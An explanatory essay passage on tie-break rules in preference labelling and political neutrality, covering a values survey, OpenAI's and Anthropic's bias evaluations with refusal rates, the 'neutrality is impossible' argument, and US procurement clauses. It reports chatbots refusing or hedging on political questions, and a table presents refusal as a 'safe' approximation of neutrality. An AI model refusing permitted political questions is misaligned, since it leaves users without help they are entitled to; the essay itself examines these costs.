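A developer could put "if unsure, choose the safer answer" to this kind of vote, though there seems to be no published vote on a tie-break rule. The result would depend on how the software grouped voters, since a small minority can be absorbed into a larger group. People may also support a rule and then dislike the answers it produces. When Huang and colleagues trained a chatbot on the public's rules, it tended to respond to contentious topics by reframing them positively instead of refusing, which some voters who agreed on the rules might not have wanted.

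It may be hard to find a default that suits everyone. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) gave 1,649 US adults ten dilemmas that each set two of five values against each other. In one, a user with little savings wants to resign after a bad day at work. The chatbot can write the resignation letter at once, which respects the user's autonomy, or first go through the user's finances and options, which the researchers count as helpfulness. The researchers also gave the dilemmas to AI models and kept the 23 that answered consistently enough.

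| Value | People who put it first | Models that put it first |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6% | 9 |
| Honesty | 22.6% | 7 |
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% | 0 |
| Equity | 7.6% | 7 |

A safety default matches the first choice of about a third of these people. But the disagreement is milder than the table suggests, because people who put safety first usually gave their second value nearly as much weight. The dilemmas also made people choose between two reasonable responses, so the results show what people prefer in a conflict, but not how they would want a rater to handle a tie.

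The study does suggest a way to find ties without a tie option. Participants saw each dilemma twice, first in one order and then with the options reversed, and changed their choice about a fifth of the time. They took nine seconds longer on those dilemmas, and Mitic and colleagues interpret the changes as indifference rather than carelessness. Showing each pair in both orders, as is done to check AI judges, could therefore find ties among human raters too, although it doubles the work.

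Harrison (2025) describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in AI models' answers on contentious topics. Prompting many of the models to be more neutral led more users to trust their answers. Developers can therefore test a default by asking people on both sides to judge the chatbot's answers.

### How developers test for even-handedness

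OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). Each topic had five versions of a question, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version asked about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version described the country as being invaded.

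GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looked for five problems:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering only one side when several are legitimate
- refusing a political question without a good reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than earlier ones. Charged liberal questions made the answers less objective than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI estimated from a sample of ordinary ChatGPT use that less than 0.01 percent of responses showed signs of political bias, partly because few users ask politically slanted questions.

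The score measures how well an answer fits OpenAI's idea of objectivity. The company wrote reference answers to illustrate its Model Spec and used them to develop the grading instructions. It also used one of the tested models as the grader. The criteria aren't neutral between defaults either. A chatbot trained to prefer hedged answers would probably do well on the criteria for opinions and one-sided coverage, while one trained to prefer refusals would lose points.

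Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) comes closer to May's idea of switching sides. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair approaching a topic from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses were equally helpful and detailed, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the chatbot refused.

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
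|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89 percent. A chatbot can be even-handed without hedging much, as Grok 4 was. A chatbot that writes an equally good one-sided essay for whichever side the user requests treats the sides alike, even though neither essay is balanced.

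The comparison between companies is weaker than the one between Anthropic's own models. Claude ran with a system prompt (instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation) that Anthropic had recently updated to ask for even-handed behavior. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results.

To check the grader, Anthropic had other models repeat some of the grading. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed only 85 percent of the time. The models were consistent with each other, but they could still share a bias.

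Both tests focused mainly on US politics. OpenAI left out answers that use web search, and Anthropic tested only one response at a time, so it could have missed a lean that builds up over a conversation. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't indicate how even-handed current chatbots are.

A more basic limit for tie-break rules is that the tests examine finished chatbots. As with reward models, a lean could have causes other than the default, and a system prompt could hide the default's effect. Developers could isolate that effect by asking the same questions, without a system prompt, of two chatbots trained identically except for how ties were treated.

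### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no AI system can be completely neutral on politics. They reason that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject, that the midpoint between left and right is also a political position, and that doing nothing favors whichever side is already stronger. They add that nobody can fully check whether an action was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.

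The objection to the midpoint applies to a preference for balanced answers, which can reward a moderate answer over a left-wing or right-wing one. It is a weak objection to half labels, which score a left-wing and a right-wing answer equally without rewarding a moderate third one. But the objection to doing nothing applies directly to half labels, since they preserved the chatbot's four-to-one lead in the earlier example.

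Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up. Quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz, they note that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they propose eight ways to approximate it. Four of these concern single answers, and three resemble defaults that raters might follow:

| Approximation | Benefit | Cost | Similar default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the question | Safe, clear and the same for every view | Gives the user no help | Safer answer |
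| Give related information without answering | Safe and impartial | Can confuse the user | Safer or evasive answer |
| Present all reasonable views | Informative and fair | Long, and someone must decide what is reasonable | Hedged answer |
| Label the answer's bias | Lets users judge it for themselves | Leaves the bias in place | None |

If a chatbot refuses questions from conservatives more often than similar ones from liberals, its refusals favor liberals overall, even if each one looks neutral and contains no political opinion. A safety default could produce the same pattern if one side's answers look riskier to raters.

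When Fisher and colleagues tested existing chatbots, GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3 percent of political opinion questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most cautious chatbot they highlighted, gave several views on 68.8 percent of questions about universal human rights, where the researchers thought a direct answer was better. These percentages are rough, because a small human check agreed with the automatic grading only 75 percent of the time. They still illustrate how a habit of presenting several views can extend to questions that a developer never meant to treat as open.

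A sensible reply to the impossibility argument is that some defaults are plainly less partisan than others. "If unsure, choose the answer that supports the governing party" and "if unsure, choose the shorter answer" both fail May's condition, but few people would call them equally biased. We can measure the difference by how far each rule shifts one side's win rate. The brevity rule shifts it only if one side's answers are more often the shorter ones.

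Fisher and colleagues could accept this, since they argue against claims of complete neutrality. The remaining disagreement is about which departures from neutrality matter most. A developer worried about a lean from pretraining may prefer labels that correct it, while one worried about its own power may prefer half labels because they involve fewer decisions about politics. Neither developer can decide which departures to accept just by measuring them.

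### Publishing the default or letting users choose

Even if no default is neutral in every sense, a developer can publish the one it uses. Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label" that would break down a chatbot's leanings by issue and list their possible sources, including its training data and the makeup of the groups that rated its answers. Knowing who the raters were is useful, but it wouldn't tell readers that the raters had to choose the safer answer when unsure.

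OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) presents the company's published Model Spec as a way for users to see whether behavior they dislike is intentional. But describing how a chatbot should answer is different from telling raters how to label ties. The Spec could call for objectivity while raters followed a separate guide that gave every tie to the shorter answer, and readers of the Spec wouldn't know.

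Disclosing a bias doesn't remove its influence. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased chatbots affected people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias. Disclosure helps most when someone can act on it, for instance by choosing another chatbot or testing the rule.

Another possibility is to vary the default. Mitic and colleagues calculated how well a small menu of chatbots could serve the people in their study. Offering two chatbots, one that prioritized only honesty and one that prioritized only autonomy, gave an average mismatch of 0.074, compared with 0.140 for the 23 existing models. The calculation assumes that each person gets the best match and that a chatbot's value to a person rises in proportion to the weight it gives their priorities. Few people would want a chatbot that prioritized only autonomy, so the result supports offering more variety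 rather than those two chatbots.

OpenAI lets users adjust ChatGPT's tone and instructions but keeps objectivity as the default. Fisher and colleagues consider also matching each user's political views, but warn that this could reinforce those views and reduce exposure to others. Letting users choose between brief and cautious answers carries less of that risk, though it could have some political effect if one side's answers tend to be shorter.

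User settings work best if the developer recorded the ties and left the tie-break out of training, so that users can use a setting to choose among answers of nearly equal quality. If raters broke every tie in favor of the shorter answer, the reward model contains a preference for brevity that a user can only try to counteract.

A default would still matter, because many people never change their settings. Mitic and colleagues make this point about chatbots in general, and add that users can't steer a chatbot away from its default unless they know what to ask for.

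### What US federal rules require vendors to disclose

In July 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14319, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". On a plain reading, this allows a disclosed default. It may also allow a brevity rule that happens to favor one side, as long as nobody intended the rule to be partisan.

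That December, the White House budget office set out the disclosure requirements in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Under the memo, agencies are to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way to report problems, and a summary of the model, system or data. These summaries often outline the training, but the memo doesn't mention rater instructions.

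Agencies that want more can ask about activities before and after the main training that affect factual accuracy. They can also request system prompts, particularly those on how a model should respond when reliable information is "incomplete, contradictory, or subject to individual interpretation". Such a request covers the chatbot's default for doubt, but not the default that raters followed when they labeled its training data. An agency might be able to get the rater instructions by asking about activities after the main training. Vought also advises agencies to avoid forcing vendors to reveal sensitive technical data, such as model weights, and a vendor might argue that its rater guide is sensitive too.

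The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turned the memo into a contract clause that May. A covered system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behavior. Because the clause concerns the system's behavior, a tie-break rule could arguably cause a violation even if the vendor didn't intend one.

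Under the Energy Department clause, contractors must test for bias, using paired prompts and ambiguous questions where feasible. On request, they must describe system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model. They must also give notice of material changes to training data sources or safety policies that are likely to affect neutrality. The clause doesn't name rater instructions either, so a vendor could make the listed disclosures without saying how raters settled ties, unless the department treated the rater guide as one of those safety policies.

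The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, moved away from the language of neutrality in 2026. Its June draft named several ways that ideological content might enter a model, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Preference labels could fall under the first two, but the draft prohibited a result and didn't ask vendors to explain each label.

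GSA issued its final clause on September 28. The clause replaced the earlier principles with a duty to use reasonable efforts to prioritize accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause also requires models to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. That favors calibrated hedging on factual questions, but it doesn't require a chatbot to present two sides of every dispute.

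The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that people could interpret this phrase very differently. A neutrality rule has the same problem as a default, because someone has to decide what counts as a departure from neutral.

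Contractors must also provide documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, even though the clause no longer lists those principles. Whether this covers rater instructions may depend on what an agency asks for. The clause took effect on October 19 for new GSA solicitations. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that formal rulemaking will follow, so the requirements could still change.

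An agency could ask a vendor about its tie-break rules without requesting model weights or a full rater guide. The vendor could provide the wording of any rule for ties or doubt, report the share of labels the rule decided, and say whether engineers later dropped, split or reassigned those labels. A vendor that never recorded ties could provide the wording but would have no direct count of the labels the rule affected.
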